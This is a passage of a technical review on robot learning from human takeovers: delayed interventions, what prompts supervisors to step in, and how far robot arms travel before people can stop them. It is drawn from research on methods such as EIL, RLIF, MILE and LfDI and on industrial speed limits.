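J₁ = −[ν ln p + (1 − ν) ln(1 − p)]

J₂ = −ln π(a_H | s), for steps under the person's control.

J₂ is the imitation loss, and J₁ measures how well the model predicted the person's decision. If the predicted probability of a takeover, p, is 0.84 and the person takes over, J₁ is 0.17. If the person does nothing, J₁ is 1.84, and training changes the networks so that the expected action is rated less objectionable. Steps without a takeover therefore also shape the policy.

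MILE did best or tied for best on four simulated tasks, but the test favoured it because the simulated supervisors used MILE's own model to decide when to intervene. The real-robot results are better evidence. With a person supervising, a robot arm learned to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole 80% of the time after four rounds of three runs each. In a study with 10 participants, MILE's model predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural-network classifier did, and better than always guessing that no takeover would happen.

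Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model uses only the current state. It therefore doesn't account for a person who sees a problem but waits a moment to see whether the robot recovers.

### How a late takeover misplaces the blame

Suppose the arm closes on the rim of the mug at step 12. A quick supervisor takes over at step 15, and a slower one at step 30, when the mug is tipping over the laptop. The table shows the labels under a simplified version of EIL's rule that uses only the window before the takeover.

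| Steps | What the robot does | Takeover at 15, 5-step window | Takeover at 30, 5-step window | Takeover at 30, 20-step window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Approaches the mug | Good | Good | Good |
| 10–11 | Lines up the gripper | Bad | Good | Bad |
| 12 | Closes on the rim | Bad | Good | Bad |
| 13–14 | Starts to lift | Bad | Good | Bad |
| 15–24 | Carries the mug around a vase | Person in control | Good | Bad |
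| 25–29 | Tips the mug over the laptop | Person in control | Bad | Bad |

With the quick supervisor, the window covers the mistake and two harmless steps, which is a small error. With the slow supervisor, the same window covers only steps 25 to 29, so the software labels the bad grip good, along with 12 more steps of carrying the mug by its rim. The cost network then learns that gripping the rim is fine and that being near a laptop is the problem.

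A wider window includes step 12 again, but it also means labeling the lining-up and the good steering around the vase as bad. Zhu and colleagues had this problem when they tried EIL with late takeovers. EIL worked poorly with both 5-step and 30-step windows when they counted everything outside the window as good, and it also worked poorly when they counted everything inside the 30-step window as bad.

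Other methods have the same difficulty. Sirius, described in the previous section, discards the 15 policy steps before a takeover. In this example, those are steps 15 to 29, so the policy still trains to copy the bad grip. MILE treats steps 12 to 29 as 18 separate decisions not to intervene, each taken as evidence that the robot was doing well enough.

RLIF handles the delay better in principle, because a reward of zero doesn't label a step as good. If a rim grip always leads to a takeover, the critic eventually gives step 12 a value of about −0.98¹⁷ ≈ −0.71. But step 29 still gets the full penalty of −1, even if the policy had just made a good move by starting to level the mug. The critic needs many runs to average out such misplaced penalties, and a supervisor's time is limited.

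Pronovost and colleagues tested the effect of delay by making the simulated supervisor intervene a fixed number of steps after the robot met the criterion for intervention. The delay worsened RLIF's performance but had little effect on RIFT's. A plausible reason is that RIFT gets part of its guidance from the starting policy, which the delay doesn't affect.

### Spreading the correction back in time

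One remedy is to estimate what the person would have done if they had reacted sooner. Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*, interpolate the person's interventions back in time. With linear interpolation, for example, if a car was steering straight ahead 10 steps before the takeover and the person's first command is 20 degrees left, the steps in between get targets of 2 degrees, 4 degrees and so on. The policy then trains on examples of a gentle early correction that nobody made.

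Bi and colleagues also split the policy into two levels. The upper level predicts a sub-goal, a state the robot should reach a little later, and the lower level chooses the actions to get there. A sub-goal depends less on the exact moment of the takeover than a single command does. Whether the driver reacts at step 15 or step 18, the car should return to the middle of its lane. In their experiments, the two-level policy trained faster and performed better in the end than one trained on ordinary demonstrations.

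Interpolation suits steering, where half a correction is usually better than none. It makes less sense for the mug, because the gripper was on the rim and should have been on the handle, and a gripper halfway between them may grasp nothing. The software also has to estimate how far back to go, which is hard if the supervisor's reaction time varies.

### Asking how late the takeover was

Zhu and colleagues get that information from the supervisor. Their method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), assumes that every action has a hidden cost and that the person takes over once the total over the last w steps exceeds a threshold α. A distracted person has a higher α than an attentive one and so lets more errors build up before taking over.

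People are bad at estimating a delay in steps, but they usually know roughly how late they were. After each takeover, or once data collection is over, the supervisor picks one of four levels:

1. The robot made a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly.
2. The robot made a serious mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within 10 steps.
3. The run was about to end unless someone intervened immediately.
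4. The robot had already crashed, or the person took over but couldn't prevent the run from ending.

The software compares pairs of segments, each w steps long, where one led to a takeover and the other didn't. A segment that led to a takeover at a threshold of 3 has a total cost above 3. A segment without a takeover at a threshold of 2 has a total cost of at most 2, so the first segment must be worse. If the second segment's threshold was 4 instead, its cost could be anything up to 4, so either segment could be worse.

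A cost network learns from these comparisons. If C₁ and C₂ are its total costs for the two segments, the predicted probability that the first is worse is

P = e^C₁ / (e^C₁ + e^C₂),

and the loss is −ln P when the first segment is in fact worse. With C₁ = 2 and C₂ = 1, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Training widens the gap between the totals without dictating which steps should carry the cost. In the mug example, the approach and the detour around the vase also occur in runs without a takeover, so raising their cost would raise both totals. The rim grip occurs mainly in runs that end in a takeover, so the cost can settle there even if it happened 18 steps earlier.

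Comparisons alone were not enough, so Zhu and colleagues added a second loss. It adds random noise to one of the expert's commands and trains the network to output a cost equal to the size of the noise. The final policy minimises its squared cost in all states and, where the person gave a command, its squared distance from that command.

They tested LfDI with human supervisors on three simulated driving tasks. A run ended if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

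| Method | Highway: terminated | Roundabout: terminated | Roundabout: completed | Intersection: terminated | Intersection: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| EIL | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

On the highway, EIL produced the fastest car, but all of its runs terminated. This fits the timeline above, because when takeovers come late, fast driving looks good until just before the crash. The highway result is an extreme case, though. On the other two tasks, EIL's runs terminated less often than HG-DAgger's, and a supervisor who reacts promptly would suit EIL better.

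LfDI's large lead on the highway also had several causes. The supervisors took over more than 2,200 times, which gave it many examples of takeover timing to learn from. It also used extra runs with nobody supervising, in which the software gave every termination a level of 4. Without those runs, the termination rate was 0.50. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the supervisors' own labels with the delay level they had been asked to aim for, the rate was 0.58. Both rates are still well below HG-DAgger's 0.85.

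Zhu and colleagues report that the supervisors' delays arose naturally, sometimes because people waited to see whether the car would recover. On several occasions the supervisor didn't react in time, and in some cases took control too late to prevent a crash.

### Measuring the cost of delay

To isolate the effect of delay, Zhu and colleagues trained HG-DAgger on a simulated humanoid, using three data sets of equal size that were meant to differ only in how late the person took over.

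| Average delay | Reward | Change from low delay |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,165 | – |
| Average | 3,714 | −11% |
| High | 3,343 | −20% |

The policy trained on the latest takeovers also terminated about three times as often as the one trained on the earliest.

The expert here was a program, because the humanoid is too hard for a person to control. The program took over when the accumulated difference between the policy's actions and its own passed a threshold, so a higher threshold meant a longer delay. A single large error could still trigger an immediate takeover. A distracted person may miss large errors as well as small ones, so the effect of human delay could be worse than the effect measured here.

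LfDI recovered some of the loss, reaching a reward of 3,863 with 150 high-delay takeovers, compared with 3,344 for HG-DAgger. The spread was more than 300 for both, so this is weaker evidence than the highway test.

Delay labels can't help with errors that nobody notices. If the car crashes in an unsupervised run, the simulator detects it and the software can assign level 4 by itself. If the arm drips coffee on the laptop while the supervisor is looking elsewhere, there is no takeover to label and no crash to detect, so the software records the whole run as acceptable. EIL, RLIF, MILE and LfDI would all learn that the drip was acceptable.

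## What makes a supervisor step in

Several of the learning methods above depend on an assumption about why people take over. The simulated supervisors in the RLIF experiments compared the robot's command with their own at a single control step, and MILE's model of a takeover also uses only the current state. *Q-OIL* tested this assumption against recordings of real people.

### Takeovers follow stalled progress

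Eight people who already knew how to steer a robot remotely each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three manipulation tasks with HIL-SERL. They watched two camera views and took over with a SpaceMouse, a small hand controller. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps. For each task, the researchers also trained a reference policy, whose critic estimated the state values V\*(s) and action values Q\*(s, a) used below.

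The recent trend in V\* predicted interventions better than the quality of the robot's current action did. V\* had usually been flat or falling before a takeover, while the ratio between Q\* for the robot's action and Q\* for the best action was almost the same whether or not anyone intervened. This is plausible, since a single bad command moves the gripper only slightly and the next one can undo it, but a supervisor can see when many commands together have achieved nothing.

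The researchers turned this into a rule:

P(takeover at step t) = α if V\*(s_t) − V\*(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise.

k is the number of steps over which the rule measures progress, δ is the least progress that counts as enough, and α and β are takeover probabilities set from the human data. Suppose k is 20 and δ is 0.02. If the value rises from 0.40 to 0.55 over 20 steps, the takeover probability is β. If it rises only to 0.41, the probability is α. The researchers searched for the k and δ that best predicted interventions and used the same pair for all people and tasks.

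The appendix compares the rule with two others on held-out data. Precision is the share of predicted interventions that happened, and recall is the share of actual interventions that the rule predicted.

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Momentary quality of the action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

The random rule's precision implies that people intervened at about 84 of every 1,000 steps. The progress rule would predict about 290 interventions in those steps, and about 51 of these predictions would be right. This precision is twice that of chance, but about five in six predictions are wrong. According to the appendix, the researchers chose k and δ using held-out data. If they tested the rule on the same data, the test was too easy.

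A bigger concern is that the link between takeovers and stalls may be partly built into the experiment. According to the paper, participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making insufficient progress, and they may have been instructed to do so. They also never saw V\*. The rule measures progress as a trained network estimates it, which may differ from what a person notices on a screen.

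The researchers ranked six learning methods by final success with four human supervisors, then repeated the ranking with simulated ones. Simulated supervisors that followed the progress rule produced the same ranking as the humans. The ranking favoured HG-DAgger when simulated supervisors reacted to momentary action quality, and HIL-SERL when they intervened at random. The study covered only four people and two tasks, but its result is a reason to be careful with the comparisons in earlier sections that used simulated supervisors.

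Stepping in did not reliably produce a better action. Depending on the participant, the human's action had a higher Q\* than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, compared with the 50% expected from choosing between the two at random. About 30% of takeovers left the arm further from the goal than when they began. Some of this may be due to the measure, because a person who sensibly backs away from a jammed part to try another grip loses progress at first.

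### Experienced supervisors wait longer

How long a person lets a stall continue depends partly on experience. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to supervise a tracked robot exploring four simulated tunnel systems. Participants all saw the same prerecorded behaviour, along with the robot's camera feed, map and planned path. They could intervene by setting a waypoint for the robot to drive to, and doing so ended the mission. The researchers later continued the simulation from that point to see how much the waypoint had helped.

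Each mission contained a planned failure. The researchers measured intervention times relative to the moment when the robot had been stuck at the failure point for 10 seconds. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than both the 11 intermediate participants and the 5 experienced ones.

The paper shows the average times only in a graph, but a rough estimate from its statistical table is that novices stepped in about 70 seconds sooner than the other participants, assuming the intermediate and experienced groups waited equally long. Within a group, times for the same mission had a standard deviation of about 110 seconds, so many novices must have waited longer than some experienced participants. The analysis also treats the 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, so the reported p-values overstate the evidence for a difference.

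The participants' explanations fit the pattern. Novices mentioned obvious signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes freed itself in that time. Even an experienced participant thought afterwards that they had been too impatient in one mission, because the robot seemed about to return to the efficient route.

Waiting to intervene did not seem to reduce how much the robot explored. It explored more of the tunnels after interventions by intermediate and experienced participants than it did alone, while novices' interventions made no significant difference. Waiting may not explain the gain, because the experienced participants also chose better waypoints. Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence out of 10, novices averaged 7.0, experienced participants 6.8 and intermediates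 4.2.

Five experienced people are too few to represent experts in general. The planned failure in three of the four missions was also a stall. Waiting is reasonable then because the robot may recover and is doing no damage in the meantime, but waiting while a mug tilts over a laptop would risk damage.

### Stepping in as signal detection

Signal detection theory describes how people decide whether something is present when the evidence is ambiguous. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people checking the outputs of AI systems, and it suits robot supervision too.

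Suppose a supervisor watches the arm carry a mug and forms an impression of how wrong the movement looks. This impression is the evidence, x. A good grip can look odd from one angle and a bad grip can look fine, so x varies in both cases, but it tends to be higher when something is wrong. The supervisor steps in when x exceeds a criterion, c. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Supervisor steps in | Supervisor waits |
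|---|---|---|
| Robot is making an error | Hit | Miss |
| Robot is doing fine | False alarm | Correct rejection |

False alarms happen outside the laboratory too. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) studied people using a coffee-making robot in public. Some of them mistook three normal behaviours for errors: gripping a cup tightly, taking two cups, and pulling hard on the capsule dispenser. The robot gripped tightly so that it wouldn't drop the cup, and took two so that a full one wouldn't be too hot to hold.

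The usual model assumes that x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 when the robot is fine and on d′ when it is making an error. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) defines d′, the sensitivity, as the distance between the two curves. With Φ again the cumulative normal distribution,

hit rate = Φ(d′ − c) and false-alarm rate = Φ(−c).

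The next table gives an invented example in which d′ = 2 and the supervisor makes 1,000 separate judgements, with the robot in error in 20 of them.

| Criterion c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors missed, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 3 | 156 |
| 1.5 | 69% | 7% | 6 | 65 |
| 2.0 | 50% | 2% | 10 | 22 |
| 2.5 | 31% | 0.6% | 14 | 6 |

Raising the criterion c lowers both rates. The supervisor in the last row rarely interrupts the robot without cause but misses 14 of the 20 errors. Improving both rates at once requires a larger d′, which might come from a better camera view or a better understanding of the robot.

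A supervisor who steps in constantly would catch every error but make the robot useless. For this reason, *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (2017) used signal detection to analyze people's judgments of whether an arm's planned movement would cause a collision. Someone who always predicts a collision has a perfect hit rate, but the researchers considered false alarms a problem because they slow down the work.

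In signal detection terms, the novices in the tunnel study may have had a lower criterion, or the experienced participants may have been better at telling a hopeless stall from a temporary one. Separating these explanations would require counting false alarms in missions without a failure, but every mission in the study included a failure.

### How trust shifts the criterion

If trust means believing that the robot seldom makes mistakes, a rational supervisor with more trust will wait for stronger evidence. Let p be the probability of an error that the supervisor expects, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. The criterion with the lowest expected cost is

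c\* = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[ (1 − p)/p × F/M ].

Suppose d′ is 2 and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. If the supervisor expects an error in 2% of judgements, the best criterion is about 1.0, which gives a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. If they expect errors in only 0.2%, the best criterion rises to about 2.15, and the hit rate falls to 44% and the false-alarm rate to 1.6%.

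Whether this is a problem depends on whether the trust is justified. Over 100,000 judgements, a robot that errs 2% of the time makes 2,000 errors, and the less trusting supervisor misses about 320 of them. If the policy then becomes ten times more reliable, it makes 200 errors and the more trusting supervisor misses about 110. The share of errors caught has halved, but fewer are missed in total. If the supervisor wrongly believes the policy has improved, they miss about 1,120 of the 2,000 errors.

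Trust has a similar effect in experiments, though the evidence comes from small studies. Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, had 11 students supervise a simulated robot that collected objects from shelves. In each trial the robot either asked for help or tried by itself, and in the second case the student could let it continue or collect the object with a joystick. At the same time, the student had to keep a cursor on a moving ball. For objects behind an obstacle, the fitted probability of letting the robot continue was

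P(continue) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), with z = 0.20T + 0.40G − 2.7,

where T is trust and G is engagement with the ball task, both on a scale of about 0 to 10. With G at 8, raising trust from 4 to 8 reduces the chance of an interruption from 21% to 11%. Engagement matters more. With trust at 8, someone whose engagement is only 4 interrupts 38% of the time. In an earlier experiment without the ball task, Mangalindan and Srivastava had seen an interruption rate of 0.173, compared with 0.095 here. A supervisor may therefore let the robot continue because they are busy as well as because they trust it.

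The formula ignores whether the robot was about to fail in that particular trial, so it predicts that trust reduces justified and unjustified interruptions alike. The study didn't test that separately. Letting the robot continue was also usually the right choice. A success without interruption earned 3 points, a failure lost 4 and an interruption earned nothing, so interrupting gave a better expected score only if the chance of failure was above 3/7, or about 43%. The robot failed 25% of the time when an obstacle was in the way.

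Trust changed gradually from trial to trial. In the fitted model, it keeps 92% of its previous value, then gains 0.78 after a success with an obstructed object or loses 0.43 after a failure. One failure reduces trust from 7 to 6.0, and four such successes in a row bring it back to just over 7. By this estimate, a supervisor who has just seen an error will trust the robot nearly as much as before after a few successes, whether or not anyone has fixed the cause.

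Low trust can also lead people to intervene when little is at stake. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), people who distrusted a program playing the video game Pong took control more often, even when the choice of move mattered only slightly. The consequences of failure should matter too. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) predicted that people would let a robot clear a bottle from a table even if they didn't trust it, because the study's scoring had no penalty for failing with the bottle.

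A supervisor who receives software alerts may use one criterion after an alert and another when there is none. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) treats the difference between the two criteria as a measure of trust in the alerts. Suppose a supervisor uses c = 1.0 after a robot asks for help and c = 2.5 otherwise. With d′ at 2, they catch 84% of the errors the robot flags but only 31% of those it doesn't. In robot-gated methods, this makes errors harder to catch when the robot is confident, because the supervisor takes the absence of a request as a sign that all is well.

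### Errors that look like progress

A stalled robot gives its supervisor several cues. It has stopped, and it may be touching a wall or repeating the same movement. An arm that smoothly carries a mug to the wrong shelf gives none of these cues. The supervisor can notice the error only by knowing both where the arm is going and where it should go.

Supervisors seem likely to step in later, or not at all, when a robot competently pursues the wrong goal. This is an inference from what prompts people to intervene, and none of the studies here measured it directly. It fits *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which says successful monitoring depends on whether people can detect the relevant cues, and lists poor interfaces and too little viewing time among the obstacles.

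In signal detection terms, a smooth error has a smaller d′. If d′ is 0.5 instead of 2, a supervisor with a criterion of 1.5 catches 16% of these errors instead of 69%. To catch 84%, they would have to lower the criterion to −0.5 and interrupt 69% of the movements that were fine. Telling supervisors to be more suspicious is therefore a poor remedy if they can't see what distinguishes the error from a good movement.

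The *Q-OIL* data can't settle the question. V\* measures progress towards the correct goal, so it would fall as the arm approached the wrong shelf. The progress rule would then predict a takeover, but a person watching the arm might see only steady movement.

The tunnel study included one error of this kind. In the third mission, the robot reached a junction and chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. It kept moving normally, and only a few participants recognised and corrected the mistake. However, the wrong turn came near the end of the mission, and participants who had already used their one intervention never saw it. The result therefore suggests that supervisors may miss such errors, but it can't be used to calculate how often they do.

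People do correct a robot that has the wrong goal in some settings. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), 120 people watched a robot arm insert shapes into holes of matching colour, and could push the arm to correct it at any time. The researchers sometimes gave it a target that was slightly off or the wrong colour. Over 7,435 episodes, people made 3,585 corrections, some early in the movement and some late. The matching colours make a wrong goal unusually easy to recognise once it is clear which hole the arm is heading for.

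Even when people notice an error, they may take several seconds to respond. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, had people assemble a bench and pack boxes with a robot arm. The arm sometimes fetched the wrong pipe, put food in the box for office supplies, failed to grasp a pipe, or paused for seven seconds. The 14 people who had to report errors unprompted took an average of 11.2 seconds to do so in assembly and 6.7 seconds in packing. These averages combine wrong choices with physical failures, so they don't show which took longer to report.

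The study also provides little evidence about errors that people miss. Its detection rates of 92% and 100% for unprompted reports count only errors that participants said they had noticed, and the researchers excluded anyone who reported seeing none. In the other group, the robot watched participants' faces and speech for signs of a problem and asked whether things were going well. One participant in this group noticed an error but hadn't planned to report it because they doubted that the robot could fix it. Members of this group also made their own reports sooner, after an average of 9.8 seconds in assembly and 4.0 in packing.

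Showing people what the robot is attending to may help them spot a wrong goal earlier. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 people told a robot to stop when it made a mistake. They stopped an error in the first step of the task after 5.5 seconds on average when the robot had ordinary animated eyes, and after 4.7 seconds when the eyes also displayed an image of what it was looking at. The slowest times were 12.7 and 9.4 seconds, respectively. All times were measured from the start of the task, so they include a period before the mistake was visible.

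A robot can also pursue a wrong goal because someone has manipulated its inputs. In simulated drone missions, people warned that a drone's position signal might be false could usually tell real attacks from false warnings by comparing the camera picture with the map. But they knew from the warning when to check, and the camera didn't depend on the false signal. A supervisor who gets no warning and sees only a manipulated camera feed has neither advantage.

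## How far a robot moves before a person can stop it

A robot keeps moving while its supervisor notices an error and reaches for the stop button. Etherton (1987), in *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor*, split the stopping time of an industrial robot into five parts: the person perceives the movement, decides to act and moves a hand, then the controller responds and the robot brakes. Working remotely adds a sixth part, the time that camera images and commands spend in transit.

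### Adding up the delay

From the start of the unwanted movement to standstill, the robot travels

distance = v × (t_perceive + t_decide + t_hand + t_signal + t_controller) + braking distance,

where v is its speed, which the formula treats as constant until the brakes act. The overrun distance is the part the robot covers before the person gives the stop command.

Suppose a remote supervisor takes 0.3 seconds to see that the arm is going wrong, 0.2 to decide and 0.15 to press the button. The network adds 0.1 seconds and the controller 0.05, for a total of 0.8 seconds. These times are assumed rather than measured. At 50 commands per second, the robot completes 40 control steps in that time, whatever its speed. The table also uses an assumed braking deceleration of 5 m/s².

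| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.01 m | 0.21 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.80 m | 0.10 m | 0.90 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.60 m | 0.40 m | 2.00 m |

Doubling the speed doubles the distance travelled before braking but quadruples the braking distance, which is v²/2a for speed v and constant deceleration a. A slow arm covers nearly all of its stopping distance during the delay before braking. If the laptop is 30 centimetres along the mug's path, an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second stops 9 centimetres short of it. At 1 metre per second, the mug is above the laptop before the supervisor has finished deciding whether to stop the arm.

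Each extra 0.1 seconds of network delay adds 2.5 centimetres of travel at 0.25 metres per second and 20 centimetres at 2 metres per second. Delay in the video adds as much travel as delay in the command, because the error has already begun when the supervisor first sees it. The average delay can understate how far the robot moves. If a connection usually takes 0.1 seconds but occasionally freezes for a second, a robot moving at 1 metre per second can travel an extra metre during the freeze.

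Engineers can limit the damage from a frozen connection by making the robot stop when signals no longer arrive. Teach pendants, the hand-held controls that people use to program industrial arms, work similarly. *Perception and orientation issues in human control of robot motion* (Gray Cobb, 1991) describes "hold-to-run" controls, which stop the arm as soon as the person lets go, and lists a hard-wired emergency stop that cuts power to the arm immediately. A stop that only blocks the policy's next action chunk would be much slower. If half a second of the current chunk remains, an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels another 12.5 centimetres.

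### A model of the person at the stop button

Research on these delays began with people who had to work within reach of a robot. A Swedish survey from 1979 found 15 accidents among 270 robots over two and a half years, or one for every 45 years of robot operation. Presses, previously the most hazardous industrial machines, had one accident per 50 years. In another Swedish sample, 27 of 36 injured people had been adjusting, repairing or programming the robot. They had to be near the robot to do this work, so one precaution was to slow it down enough for them to stop it in time.

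Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, proposed a model to work out how slow that was. Their total is

T = T_p + T_d + T_m,

for perceiving, deciding and moving the hand. The perception time depends on how easily the person can distinguish a dangerous movement from a normal one:

T_p = I_p + K_p e^−(Δ−δ).

Δ is this ease of distinction, and δ is the threshold, the minimum needed to notice the movement. I_p is the shortest perception time, and K_p is the maximum added delay, reached when the movement is barely noticeable. With the paper's example values, T_p is 300 milliseconds at the threshold and approaches 50 as the movement becomes more obvious. One unit above the threshold, it is 50 + 250 × 0.37 ≈ 142 milliseconds. Below the threshold, such as when the person's back is turned, the person cannot, under the model, reasonably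 be expected to notice the movement.

Helander and colleagues expected Δ to depend on the arm's speed, its size, its contrast with the background and whatever else the person was doing. They left the weights to later experiments, so the equation has a plausible form but can't yet predict the delay in a particular workplace.

For the hand, they used Fitts' law, which relates the time a movement takes to its length and the size of the target:

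T_m = I_m log₂(D/S + 0.5).

D is the distance to the button, S is the button's size and I_m is a constant of about 70 to 120 milliseconds. For a button 2.5 centimetres wide and 20 centimetres away, the logarithm is about 3.1, so the movement takes between 0.22 and 0.37 seconds.

Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, measured how long people took to reach and press an emergency stop. Twelve men watched an industrial arm repeat a task while holding down a touch pad on a mock pendant. When the arm moved erratically, they let go of the pad and pressed an emergency stop elsewhere on the pendant. The timer started when they released the pad and ended when they pressed the stop, so it excluded the time they took to notice the error and decide.

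Average reach times ranged from 0.110 to 0.169 seconds, depending on the button's position and size. They were shortest for buttons on the front of the pendant, where the hand didn't have to change direction. Doubling the button's diameter from half an inch to an inch saved only about 0.01 seconds on average. Fitts' law, with the constants above, predicts a saving of at least 0.06 seconds for any reach over 5 centimetres, so it overestimated the effect of button size here.

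These times are short because the button was already in the person's hands. *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987) reports on a visit to a factory where operators cleaned a welding robot's tip about 30 times a day and couldn't reach the emergency stop while doing so. They paused the robot first, but there had already been one close call during programming, when a power disruption made the arm drop suddenly. If someone has to walk to the button, getting there could easily be the longest part of the delay.

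To avoid contact, the person has to finish responding before the arm covers the distance d between them, so T must be less than d/v. (The paper prints this ratio upside down.) Being late is only one way to fail, however. The person may also see the movement in time and wrongly judge it harmless. Helander and colleagues therefore add the two probabilities:

P(contact) = P(late response) + P(wrong decision).

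Slowing the robot reduces the first probability but may not reduce the second. Helander and colleagues suggest that pressure to keep a production line moving could make operators reluctant to press the button. In signal detection terms, the operators would raise their criterion.

### Overrun in the pilot experiment

Helander and colleagues then ran a pilot with nine men aged 20 to 60. In each trial, a robot arm moved back and forth 20 to 30 times between a start position and a target. On three randomly chosen movements, it continued past the target, and the man had to hit a palm-sized emergency button. The arm moved at 15, 25, 35 or 45 centimetres per second.

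| Arm speed | Average distance past the target | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm/s | 6.0 cm | 400 ms |
| 25 cm/s | About 7.5 cm | 310 ms |
| 45 cm/s | 10.9 cm | 250 ms |

The distance rose linearly with speed, but much less than proportionally. Cutting the speed by two-thirds, from 45 to 15 centimetres per second, cut the distance by only 45%, because the men took longer to respond to the slower arm. Helander and colleagues attribute the difference in response time to faster overruns being easier to perceive.

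A line through the two end points is

distance ≈ 3.6 cm + 0.16 s × v.

The men may have needed to see the arm about 3.6 centimetres beyond the target, whatever its speed, and then taken another 0.16 seconds to stop it. This split can't be exact, since the hand movement alone took about 0.16 seconds in some of Collins's tests. But it would explain the pattern, because people recognise an overrun partly by how far the arm has gone, and a slow arm takes longer to go that far.

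These times are close to the best one could expect. The men had practised two overruns at 25 centimetres per second, knew exactly where the arm should stop, and expected it to go too far, so they didn't have to judge whether to press the button. A supervisor watching a learned policy rarely has a target line to compare the movement with, and the robot may follow exactly the right path while making a different mistake, such as holding a mug by its rim.

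An average overrun can also leave out the worst cases if it includes only the times when someone pressed the button. Suppose a person stops nine unexpected movements after 8 centimetres each but fails to notice a tenth, which ends in a collision. The average would still be 8 centimetres. *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* therefore measured overrun and also counted failures to respond. Nine male volunteers aged 20 to 30 watched a General Electric arm move at selected slow speeds and pressed a button when it passed its expected stopping point.

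The experiment was a response to the danger of a robot arm crushing someone against a fixed object, which a slow arm can do as well as a fast one. Around the same time, *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987) questioned whether reaction time was the main problem. A technician concentrating on a repair may not notice the movement.

*A study of human performance* (Beauchamp, 1989) tested some of the conditions that make detection harder. Nine participants, five students and four industrial workers, monitored a robot while doing another task. The arm travelled further before they responded when the other task was more demanding, when the movement began at the edge of their vision, and when the light was as low as 10 lux. Above 100 lux, more light made no difference. The speed of the arm and the demands of the other task had important effects. The effect of the other task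 is relevant to robot-gated systems, where the supervisor is supposed to be doing something else.

### The 250 millimetres per second limit

The best-known speed limit for working close to an industrial robot is 250 millimetres per second, or about 10 inches per second. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA, 1987) cited it as the American standard's recommended maximum while a person programs a robot with a teach pendant. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) endorsed the same figure. The limit is meant for a person working beside the arm with the controls in hand, and a robot doing its normal job may move much faster.

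Researchers disagreed about whether human reaction times justified this number. Etherton suggested 25 centimetres per second as a speed at which people could recognise a hazard and react to it. Helander and colleagues called the limit "clearly arbitrary", and Helander and Karwan added that members of the committees involved had recognised this too. A few years later, Gray Cobb wrote that experiments on safe speeds supported the limit.

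Other organisations had chosen lower limits. Underwriters Laboratories, a US company that tests products for safety, proposed 6 inches (about 15 centimetres) per second, based on industry experience and foreign recommendations. The Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association recommended 14 centimetres per second, derived from a 1984 experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues.

In that experiment, 11 people pressed a button that should have raised the robot arm. The arm moved towards them instead, as if they had pressed the wrong button. They took an average of 0.53 seconds to stop it, and two standard deviations above that average is 1.42 seconds. A person programming a robot may have their face 20 to 30 centimetres from the arm to see what it is doing. The next table applies both times to each proposed limit.

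| Proposed limit | Speed | Distance in 0.53 s | Distance in 1.42 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association | 14 cm/s | 7 cm | 20 cm |
| Underwriters Laboratories | 15 cm/s | 8 cm | 22 cm |
| Beauchamp | 17 cm/s | 9 cm | 24 cm |
| American standard and ISO | 25 cm/s | 13 cm | 36 cm |

At 25 centimetres per second, a person with an average response stops the arm in time, but the arm hits a slow responder even from 30 centimetres away. So the disagreement about the speed limit is partly about whom it should protect. Beauchamp assumed the same viewing distance and concluded that 17 centimetres per second should be the maximum for robots without a dead-man switch, which stops the robot when the person lets go.

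Allowing for two standard deviations is also less safe than it sounds. The standard deviation of response times in Sugimoto's experiment was about 0.45 seconds, nearly as large as the average, so the times must have been skewed, with some very slow responses. If they followed a log-normal distribution, a common model for skewed times, about 18% of responses would be too slow to stop an arm that starts 20 centimetres away and moves at 25 centimetres per second. At 14 centimetres per second, about 4% would be too slow. These estimates are rough because the experiment had only 11 participants, and they leave out braking.

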